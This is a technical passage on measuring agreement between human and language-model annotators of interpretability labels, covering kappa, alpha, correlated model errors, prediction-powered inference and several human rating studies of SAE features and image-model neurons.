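| Categories, equal number of answers per item | Fleiss' kappa | The overall share of each answer |
| Any of these, with missing answers | Krippendorff's alpha | How disagreement is measured |
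| Numerical scores | ICC | The version and the spread of scores |

### Customary thresholds

Researchers often interpret kappa using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff recommended relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. For the ICC, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* treats 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 as the lower limits of moderate, good and excellent reliability.

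None of these numbers is based on how much disagreement would undermine a conclusion. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement in the first table is "moderate" for one batch and "substantial" for the other, although the annotators disagreed ten times in each.

It makes more sense to set a threshold for each use. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator, and recommends using the test only when alpha among the human annotators is at least 0.2. In the paper's simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. An alpha of 0.2 is enough to show that people agree more than they would by chance, but it is far too low for a set of reference answers, for which Imran and Zaman suggest a kappa of at least 0.6 between two experts.

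### Comparing labels written in free text

These coefficients can't compare free-text labels directly. If one annotator writes "Arabic script" and another writes "text in Arabic, Farsi or Urdu", a literal comparison counts this as a disagreement even though the labels cover nearly the same text. Free-text labels also have no fixed list of possible answers from which to calculate chance agreement.

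One solution is to match labels by meaning. A person or language model can judge whether two labels are equivalent, or software can measure their similarity, as in embedding scoring. A similarity score needs a baseline, because labels for unrelated features may look fairly similar when they all describe patterns in text. Similarity scores can also hide important differences. Calderon and colleagues compared four models' descriptions of abstract shapes with human ones. The models' average similarity to people was almost identical, between 0.77 and 0.79, but only one model passed the team's test for replacing a human annotator.

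Alternatively, the researcher can compare labels on a shared prediction task, by running a test such as detection or fuzzing with each label on the same snippets and calculating kappa on the yes/no answers. The labels "year 2000" and "year 2000 and 2001" are worded similarly, but can give different answers on a snippet containing "2001". Comparing predictions is closer to testing what a label is for than comparing wording is. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that measures of similarity between labels stayed high even when the labels' scores varied substantially.

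The prediction task has the same weaknesses as those tests. If no snippet contains "2001", the two labels will seem to agree perfectly. A scorer that only counted marks, like Chen's rule, would give the same answers for any two labels.

### Shared errors

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the answers are correct. Suppose two language models each grade labels with 90 per cent accuracy. They agree on 82 per cent of the labels if their errors are independent and on all of them if their errors are identical, though their accuracy is the same in both cases. High agreement between two models could therefore mean that both are good graders or that both make the same mistakes.

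Models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models are therefore not necessarily more independent.

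Majority voting does little to correct errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

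The number of independent opinions that a panel is worth can be estimated as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine model judges, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one.

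These studies did not involve feature labels, so the exact figures may not carry over. But there is no obvious reason models would stop sharing misconceptions when they grade labels. A second model's approval should therefore count for less than an independent opinion, and approval from the model that wrote the label should count for even less.

### Items that are not independent

The same formula applies to the items. Labels for features of one model tend to succeed or fail together, because they come from the same SAE, corpus and prompt. Claims from one paper share authors and methods. Suppose a study checks 200 labels, 20 from each of ten models, and the correlation between results within a model is 0.1. The 200 labels then carry about as much information as 200/(1 + 19 × 0.1) = 69 independent ones, so an ordinary confidence interval would be much too narrow.

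A cluster bootstrap accounts for correlation between labels from the same model. The researcher draws ten models at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all 20 labels from each model drawn. The researcher then calculates kappa on this sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the kappa values form the confidence interval. With only ten models, this interval is rough. If all the labels come from one model, there are no other models to draw, and more labels from that model cannot show whether the result holds for others.

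### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

Even if human verdicts are the standard, people don't have to check every label. Suppose a language model grades 10,000 labels and passes 70 per cent, and people then grade a random 200 of the 10,000. On these 200, the model passes 72 per cent and the people pass 62 per cent, so the model's pass rate is about 10 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the model's overall pass rate gives a corrected estimate of 60 per cent.

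This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. With f for the model's verdicts and Y for the human ones (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), N for the number of machine labels and n for the number audited, the estimate is

θ̂ = mean of f over all N labels − mean of (f − Y) over the n audited labels

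and its standard error is

SE = √( σ²_(f−Y)/n + σ²_f/N )

Suppose the model alone passed 24 of the audited labels, and the people alone passed 4. The difference f − Y is then 1 for 24 labels, −1 for 4 and 0 for the other 172. Its variance is 28/200 − 0.10² = 0.13. The variance of the model's verdicts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This gives √(0.13/200 + 0.21/10,000), or about 0.026. The audit alone would give an estimate of 62 per cent with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 0.034. People would have to judge about 350 labels to get the same precision without the model. (The formula treats the audited labels as a separate sample, but the overlap is too small to matter here.)

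The correction removes the model's bias only if the audit is a random sample, and it saves work only if the model is reasonably good. If the model had passed 50 audited labels that people rejected, and people had passed 30 that the model rejected, the estimate would still be 60 per cent, but its standard error would be 0.044, which is larger than it would be without the model.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a factor λ that sets how much the estimate relies on the model:

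θ̂ = λ × (mean of f over all N labels) + mean of (Y − λf) over the n audited labels

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 removes the model from the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. In the first example, the best λ is about 0.75 and the standard error is 0.025. In the second, the best λ is about 0.1, which brings the standard error back to 0.034.

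Researchers can also use these formulas to plan an audit. If the disagreements were as in the first example, reaching a standard error of 0.02 would take about 340 audited labels, compared with 590 without the model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives sample sizes for this kind of design and warns that treating the model's verdicts as human ones leads researchers to underestimate the required sample size.

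Comparisons between groups need more care than overall rates. For example, if a model grades labels in later layers more leniently, its grades could make those labels look better when human grades would show no difference. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on machine labels that were 90 per cent accurate. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

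Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, gives each item a corrected value that can go into the regression:

Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

Here ĝᵢ is a prediction of the human verdict, based on the machine label and anything else known about the item. Rᵢ is 1 if people audited the item and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of an audit. If people audit 200 labels out of 10,000 at random, πᵢ is 0.02 and each error found counts 50 times, to account for similar errors among the unaudited labels. If ĝᵢ is 1 and the person rejects the label, the corrected value is 1 − 50 = −49. This value is meaningless as a verdict on one label, but the errors cancel out over the whole set. The researcher can audit doubtful labels more often, as long as every label has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

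Human annotators make mistakes too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to audits in which ordinary annotators label the whole sample and an expert reviews part of it. The expert must see some items on which the annotators agree, or the errors they share would stay hidden. In the paper's experiments, when the ordinary annotators' answers were informative, the method reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using only the expert's labels. The target is still the verdict the expert would give, so if experts misjudge what a feature does, the correction will reproduce their mistake.

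### When a model may replace a human annotator

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test compares a language model with individual people, using at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items. The test sets each person aside in turn and compares that person's answers and the model's with those of the remaining annotators. The model wins a comparison if a statistical test, with an allowance for the model's lower cost, shows that it matches the remaining annotators about as well as the person does. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

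At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, but the results varied within a single dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

Omar and colleagues adapted the idea for data in which different people label different items. They take three human answers per item, replace one with the model's, and calculate alpha before and after. The model passes if they can be statistically confident that disagreement, 1 − α, has grown by less than 10 per cent. If human alpha is 0.70, for example, they must be confident that alpha stays above 0.67 after the replacement.

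They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompt for each, models passed in only 47 per cent of the model-dataset combinations. Every model tested on a set of restaurant reviews passed, but none did on a dataset about loneliness, where alpha fell from 0.90 to 0.61 at best under the default prompt. Because results vary this much between tasks, passing on restaurant reviews is little evidence that a model can judge feature labels.

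A pass doesn't ensure that researchers draw correct conclusions from the answers either. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models repeat 37 annotation tasks from social science, varied the prompts, and used the answers to test 2,361 hypotheses. Some hypotheses stated that one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. A claim that one SAE design produces better labels than another has the same form.

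The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, averaged over cases with and without a real difference. In 94 per cent of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced labels that did. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 per cent. A researcher who tries several configurations and reports only one could therefore support almost any conclusion, even without meaning to. The models date from the GPT-4o period and newer ones may well do better, but accuracy alone was not a reliable safeguard. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how much humans agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion.

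Their results weaken the case for statistical correction. Correction brought false positives down to about the intended rate, but it missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and machine labels. On average, 1,000 human labels used alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that included the models. This is consistent with the theory, under which correction gives valid intervals but can't make a weak model informative. The results suggest that the savings in the worked example depend on a fairly accurate model and enough audited labels.

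Models also change after a study has validated them. Imran and Zaman recommend keeping a fixed set of 50 to 100 expert-labelled items and rerunning the model on it whenever the model version or prompt changes. A fall in kappa would show that the model has drifted. With 100 items, balanced answers and a kappa of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.08, so a set this size can reveal a large change but could easily miss a small one.

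## Studies in which people label or rate model components

These agreement coefficients all require at least two people to judge the same item separately. Early studies of features in language models often did not do this. Four studies from 2024 asked people whether features or neurons were interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can find a clear pattern in what activates them. None of them reports a figure for agreement between raters, and for two of them one cannot be calculated.

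### Blinded ratings of SAE features

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Gated SAE. Standard SAEs of the time underestimated how strongly features were active, because the training penalty on large values reduced all of them. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first computation. To compare how well people could understand features from the two designs, the team had five people rate 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven people rate 192 from Gemma-7B.

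The raters saw features in random order and did not know which SAE or layer each came from, except that a software problem revealed which Gemma features came from attention layers. For each feature, the rater looked for an explanation of its behaviour, especially of its strongest activations, and wrote down any explanation they found. The rater then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

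Judging by the numbers, no two people rated the same feature. The Pythia features came from 30 SAEs, with two designs at each of 15 places in the model. Each of the five raters judged one feature from each SAE, which makes 150 ratings for 150 features. The Gemma numbers work out the same way, so we cannot tell whether a second person would have given the same answers.

The study design still works for comparing two kinds of SAE. The analysis pairs each Gated feature with a standard one that the same person rated at the same place in the model, so a strict rater lowers both ratings without changing the difference. With "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated features are at least comparable, which seems right. Inconsistent raters would add noise,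 but they would be unlikely to favour one kind of SAE without knowing which was which.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used much the same procedure for JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Five people each rated one feature from each of 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, giving 405 ratings. This time they saw examples from the whole range of activations and judged whether the feature was mostly monosemantic. JumpReLU features got ratings similar to those of two rival designs, but with only 135 ratings per design, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in the share of "yes" answers.

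The paper does not state whether the five raters saw the same feature from each SAE. If they did, anyone with the raw ratings could calculate Fleiss' kappa for 81 features. If each rater saw a different feature, agreement between raters cannot be calculated.

### Ratings by researchers

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had people describe and rate features and neurons of Pythia-70M. The raters came from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, although the paper calls them crowdworkers. For each component, they saw the tokens that activated it most strongly, the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the team switched it off, and example texts with the activations highlighted. They then wrote a description and rated, from 0 to 100, how interpretable the component was and how complex its meaning was.

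Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 for interpretability, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6. The features that most influenced the model's choice between singular and plural verbs averaged 62.3, and those that most influenced a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies averaged 81.5. The paper doesn't give the number of raters per component, so readers can't tell whether more than one person rated any component.

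Even high agreement between raters would have been weak evidence that their descriptions were correct, because Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often made the same mistake. Raters tended to describe features by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns, such as "plural nouns", which a model needs for choosing verb forms. A rater who wrote the wrong description could still have given the feature a high rating, since raters scored how clear the pattern seemed and nobody checked the descriptions on new text.

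Another part of the paper did test human judgements. The team trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They inspected the 67 features in the circuit behind its predictions and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. This raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. Accuracy was no higher when the team used gender labels to choose the 55 features instead. These results support the judgements as a group, even without a second rater, though some of the 55 features may have been misjudged.

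Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, rated their own features. Two of them inspected 30 random features from each of 14 SAEs. They set a fairly high bar for calling a feature interpretable, requiring, for example, a clear pattern in all 20 of its strongest examples and throughout a random selection of weaker ones. By this standard, 80 per cent of the GPT-2 Small features were interpretable. The team also looked at the ten features most closely tied to each of that model's 144 attention heads, and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles.

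The two raters inspected the 30 features "collectively", which could mean that they worked together or that they divided the features between them. Either way, each feature has one verdict. If both had rated every feature before discussing their ratings, they would have had two verdicts for each of 420 features.

| Study | Raters | Question | Answers per component | Can anyone calculate agreement? |
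|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated SAEs | 5 and 7 | Interpretable: yes, maybe or no | 1 | No |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU SAEs | 5 | Mostly monosemantic: yes, maybe or no | Not stated | Only if raters saw the same features |
| Marks and colleagues | Machine learning researchers, number not stated | Interpretability from 0 to 100 | Not stated | Only if raters saw the same components |
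| Kissane and colleagues | 2 authors | Clear explanation or not | 1 | No |

### Why the strongest examples are not enough

A label that is far too broad can look accurate if raters see only the inputs that activate a component most strongly. Suppose a neuron in an image model fires only on Dalmatians but is labeled "animal". Its top images all show animals, so raters will accept the label, even though the neuron does not fire on most animals.

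*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that ratings based only on strongly activating inputs measure only recall, here the share of those inputs that the label covers. Raters don't see the other inputs that fit the label, so they can't tell whether the neuron responds to them. They don't see the neuron's weaker activations either. Earlier crowd studies of image models, including Network Dissection's, worked this way.

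The team instead gives people an easier task. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, sees a label and 15 images and selects the images that contain the concept. The worker doesn't need to know anything about the neuron. The label's score is the simulation score with people in place of the scorer. It is the correlation, over all N images, between the neuron's activation aᵢ on image i and the workers' answer cᵢ, which is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The label "animal" would score poorly for the Dalmatian neuron because cᵢ would be 1 for thousands of images that don't activate it.

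The drawback is that a single label costs $600, which covers three answers at $0.004 each for each of the 50,000 images the team used. The images come from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes.

### Choosing which images to show

A small random sample would take less work but would often be useless. A typical class makes up one image in a thousand, so 180 random images would include none from that class about 84 per cent of the time.

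Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. In theory, the best probabilities are proportional to the size of each image's contribution to the correlation:

q*(xᵢ) ∝ |(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄)|

Here ā and c̄ are the averages over all images. The workers haven't supplied cᵢ yet at this point, so the team substitutes a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The revised version of the study, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR as *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), mixes this with some random sampling:

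q(xᵢ) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(xᵢ) + 0.2 × (1/N)

Each sampled image then gets a weight of (1/N)/q(xᵢ) in the calculation, so an image ten times as likely to be selected as in a random sample counts a tenth as much. The random part gives every image some chance of selection and keeps any weight from exceeding 5.

This helps mainly with concepts that SigLIP can already recognise. In a test with 180 images per neuron, *Beyond Top Activations* compares the estimated correlations with the true ones. SigLIP recognised the concepts of about half the neurons almost perfectly, and for these the average error was 9 per cent of the true value, compared with 68 per cent under random sampling. For about a tenth of the neurons, SigLIP was little better than guessing, and the average error was 27 per cent with both methods.

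### Pooling unreliable votes

Workers also make mistakes. In the preprint's test, nine workers rated each of 300 images for clear concepts such as "lizard", and 13 per cent of their answers differed from ImageNet's labels. When a concept is rare, false alarms outnumber correct "yes" answers, as in detection on ordinary text. If 10 images out of 1,000 contain the concept, more than nine in ten "yes" answers would be wrong at this error rate.

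Bayesian pooling turns the votes on an image into a probability that the concept is really there. If β is the probability before anyone votes (the prior), η is the error rate, and k of m workers say "yes", then

P(concept | votes) = β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [β(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − β)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

With a prior of 1 per cent and an error rate of 13 per cent, if all three workers say "yes", the first term is 0.01 × 0.87³ = 0.0066 and the second is 0.99 × 0.13³ = 0.0022. The probability that "yes" is correct is therefore 0.0066/0.0088, or about 75 per cent. If two workers say "yes", a majority vote would still accept the image, but the terms are 0.0010 and 0.0146 and the probability is about 6 per cent. This is because the "no" cancels one "yes", which leaves the evidence of a single vote.

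A prior of 1 per cent suits a random image, but the sampling step is designed to pick images that are likely to contain the concept. The version that worked best uses SigLIP to set a separate prior for each image. If that prior is 50 per cent, two "yes" votes out of three raise the probability to 87 per cent.

The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every image. One of the labels in the study was "ground beetle", and the instructions told workers to search for pictures if they didn't know the term. Three workers could easily make the same mistake about a similar beetle, and the formula would then overstate how likely their answer is to be correct. The team tried letting the error rate vary between images, but this gave slightly worse results.

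### How much the method saves

Oikarinen and colleagues now estimate that choosing the images cuts the number needed about 13-fold and pooling cuts the number of ratings per image about 3-fold. Together they cut the cost about 40-fold compared with random sampling and majority voting at the same accuracy. The preprint's estimates were much higher.

| | Preprint (2025) | CVPR version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
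| Workers' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Prior, if the same for all images | 1% | 5% |
| Saving from choosing images | 30 times | 13 times |
| Saving from pooling votes | 5 times | 3 times |
| Combined saving | 150 times | 40 times |
| Images and workers per label | 90 images, 2 workers | 180 images, 3 workers |
| Cost of testing 1,000 labels | $720 instead of $108,000 | $2,160 instead of $90,000 |

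With the newer error rate and prior, three "yes" votes out of three give a probability of about 66 per cent, and two out of three give about 15 per cent. The error rate nearly doubled when the team extended its test from five neurons to ten, although the website and the entry requirements for workers stayed the same. Other studies therefore can't assume that either error rate applies to them. Some of the "errors" may also come from ImageNet's labels, which *Beyond Top Activations* acknowledges are sometimes wrong or ambiguous.

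Several workers rated each image, so their agreement can be calculated, unlike in the Gated SAE study. If their mistakes were independent, two workers with a 23 per cent error rate would agree on 65 per cent of images. Kappa would be only 0.29 even if half the images contained the concept, which is too low for most customary thresholds. With pooling, however, the team expects the final correlations to be off by 20 to 25 per cent on average. That is accurate enough to compare methods over many neurons.

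### Which labelling method did best

The team spent the $2,160 comparing five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose a label from a list of concepts. Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to describe the images that activate the neuron most. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test possible explanations. Linear Explanations fits a weighted mix of concepts to all of a neuron's activations, but here it could use only one. The team excluded Network Dissection and MILAN because they scored too low in an automatic test.

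The table gives the average correlation for each method, first with the same prior for every image and then with SigLIP's priors.

| Method | ResNet-50, same prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP priors | ViT-B-16, same prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
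| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. The two methods that rely on language models did no better than the simpler ones. Their labels were too specific because they focused on the strongest examples, and the labels varied more in quality. Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA on GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect on Llama 3.1 8B, so current models might write better labels. Those labels would probably still be too specific if the models saw only the strongest examples.

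The size of Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect depends on SigLIP's priors. With the same prior for every image, the lead is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.06 and 0.43), but with SigLIP's priors it is significant for both. This is a little worrying because Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to find its labels. If SigLIP wrongly gives pictures of twigs a high score for "lizard", Linear Explanations might label a twig neuron "lizard", and SigLIP's priors would then make that label look better than it is.

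The paper gives some reasons to trust the ranking anyway. Linear Explanations also came first when the team used the labels to find neurons that could classify images from three other datasets, although it nearly tied with CLIP-Dissect on one of them. The columns without SigLIP's priors are also noisy. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that SigLIP alone is about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label, and this study bought 540. For concepts as easy to recognise as ImageNet classes, human ratings alone may not be worth the money at this scale.

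None of the methods did well in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.245 means the label accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. A yes-or-no concept can't get a perfect score because it can't predict every rise and fall, but the labels clearly leave out most of what these neurons respond to.

### What human ratings can and cannot settle

People's ratings are better for comparing groups of components or labels than for deciding how good any one group is. In the crowd study, changing the rule for pooling ratings changed the scores a lot but left the ranking of the methods much the same. A claim such as "80 per cent of features are interpretable" depends on how strict the raters were, and a sample of 30 adds uncertainty. Kissane and colleagues found 60 per cent of features interpretable in one layer of GPT-2 Small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 41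 to 77 per cent. That interval reflects only sampling error, because it was calculated as if every rating were correct.

Authors who rate their own components may also unintentionally interpret doubtful cases in their favour. Kissane and colleagues describe a feature that fires on a word that came before "board" earlier in the text, such as "black" after an earlier "blackboard". They wrote a simple rule for this pattern and, in a million tokens, found 68 matches where the feature did not fire. After checking all 68, they decided that "board" was clearly not the expected next word, so the feature correctly did not fire. They may well be right, but the label as written covers those cases, and they had proposed the label themselves. Someone who knew neither the label nor the feature's activity could have judged whether "board" was a likely next word.

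Crowd workers have no such stake in the result, but researchers can measure their error rate only on questions whose answers are already known. Oikarinen and colleagues used ImageNet classes that they considered fairly unambiguous, and the workers still got 23 per cent of the answers wrong. The rate could be much higher for labels that require expert knowledge, such as a grammatical pattern or a type of software bug. The team warns that crowd ratings may therefore favour simple labels over more complex ones, and suggests hiring experts for specialised subjects.

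## Studies that give people and language models the same labelling task

A person and a language model may disagree about a feature because they judged it differently or because they were given different tasks. Having both answer the same question about the same items largely rules out the second explanation. It helps to have a second person answer too, because nobody should expect a model to match people much better than people match each other.

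### Intruder detection

The simplest task that people and models can share does not need a label at all. In intruder detection, the annotator sees five snippets of text and picks the one that does not activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, set it up as follows:

1. Sort the snippets that activate a feature by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and pick one group at random.
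2. Draw four snippets of 32 tokens from that group and mark the active tokens.
3. Add the intruder, a snippet that activates other features but not this one. Mark random tokens in it, about as many as in the other four.
4. Show the five snippets as a numbered list and ask which one is the intruder.
5. Repeat with new snippets. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten groups.

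Random guessing scores 20 per cent. Matching the number of marks makes it hard to succeed by counting them, which is how Chen's rule succeeded on fuzzing. A bad label can't cause a low score, as in Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test.

Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, mostly with 10 to 20 prompts per feature. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when the snippets came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same task had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The ordinary correlation with the human scores was 0.84 for Claude's intruder scores, and lower for two other tasks, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection.

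Claude mostly scored lower than the people. Paulo and Belrose welcome this, because it suggests that the model is not finding patterns too convoluted for people to see. But a model can also score low for trivial reasons. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, ran intruder detection on features of a model that predicts protein structures, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only annotator. On 20 controls with a known pattern, its accuracy was 0.17 when they limited its answers to 16 tokens and 0.97 when they allowed 512. On the features under study, a simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked did slightly better than Claude (0.36 against 0.34). A high intruder score therefore shows that the examples have something in common, but it may be something shallower than what a label later describes.

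The human scores are noisy too. If a person's true accuracy on a feature is 65 per cent, a score based on 15 prompts has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Paulo and Belrose checked agreement between two people on 40 features, with only three to five prompts each. The two people's scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. This shows that people broadly agree, but it doesn't show whether Claude agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

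### Matching answers and matching scores

Most pipelines produce labels, so a closer test has people write a label and then use it. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a way of training SAEs that discourages several features from sharing one concept, and used GPT-5-mini as the scorer to check that the features stayed interpretable. To validate the scorer, they recruited three annotators from a university. For each of 30 features, an annotator read 15 texts that activated it, wrote a one-sentence label, and picked which of 15 new texts should also activate it. The language models in the pipeline received the same texts and nearly the same instructions.

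Each annotator gave 450 answers, and on average 97.3 per cent of them matched GPT-5-mini's. Agreement was weaker on the scores of the 30 features, where a feature's score is the share of its 15 texts that the annotator or model got right. The correlation between human and model scores averaged 0.74.

The two figures can diverge because the correlation, like the ICC, depends on how much the features differ from one another, while the share of matching answers does not. Imagine that a person and a model give different answers on 12 of the 30 features, for one text each. They match on 438 of 450 answers, or 97.3 per cent, but the correlation could be almost anything:

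| Model's scores | Person's scores | Matching answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features at 15/15, 15 at 14/15 | Six of the first group at 14/15, six of the second at 15/15 | 97.3% | 0.20 |
| 15 features at 15/15, 15 at 5/15 | Six of the first group at 14/15, six of the second at 6/15 | 97.3% | 0.99 |

The features in the first row are so alike that a single answer reverses their order. Jin and colleagues' data are probably closer to this row than to the second, since the average score was about 0.92 for most of the SAE designs they tested. The correlation also depends on which answers differ. One annotator differed from the model on 10 answers and had a correlation of 0.74, while another differed on 11 and had one of 0.86.

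The share of matching answers better shows whether the model's individual answers resemble a person's, while the correlation better shows whether the model would rank features as a person would. Neither shows that the answers are right. If GPT-5-mini was also right on 92 per cent of the texts for these 30 features, it made about 36 mistakes. No annotator differed from it on more than 15 answers, so each would have made at least 21 of the same mistakes. Some features probably fire in ways that the 15 examples don't reveal, and replacing the model with a person would not have helped with those.

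Jin and colleagues do not report how well the annotators agreed with one another, so it is hard to say how good 97.3 per cent is. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) does report this, for a different kind of component. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Two people and a model scorer each gave yes-or-no answers for 150 texts, six for each of 25 experts in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two people agreed on 81 per cent of the texts, with a kappa of 0.49. The model agreed with people on 86 per cent, with a kappa of 0.60. Each kappa has an uncertainty of about 0.15, so the difference may be due to chance. Given how often the two people disagreed, 86 per cent is about as high as anyone could expect on this task.

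### Judging an answer that the system has chosen

In other studies, people start with more than the examples. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that gives each feature one label for the text that activates it and another for the words it promotes, and writes a sentence linking the two. For example, one feature activates on text about tourism and makes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely.

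For the input label, the agent reads activating texts or inserts tokens from the model's vocabulary into short templates to see which activate the feature. The label passes if at least 80 per cent of the texts written to fit it activate the feature and at least 80 per cent of near misses do not. For the output label, the agent amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely. The label scores higher for covering promoted tokens and lower for covering suppressed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then rates the linking sentence from 1 to 5, and the pass mark is 4. The agent revises whatever fails, for up to ten rounds. Across 250 features, the share that passed all three tests rose from 8 to 80 per cent.

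Two authors separately checked 40 features, chosen to include low, middling and high ratings, without seeing the model's ratings. Their weighted kappa was 0.841 for how plausible the link was. They also sorted each feature into one of three classes: the input and output have the same meaning, the meaning shifts in an understandable way, or there is no clear connection. They chose the same class for 28 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.576.

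The two kappas are not directly comparable, because the weighted one counts near misses as partial agreement. But the ordinary kappa for whether a link deserved at least a 4 was 0.826, so the two people were more consistent about plausibility than about the three classes. Their disagreements about the classes also look systematic. When two people use three classes at the same rates, chance agreement is at least one third, so 70 per cent agreement can't give a kappa above 0.55. The reported kappa is higher, so one person must have used some class more often than the other.

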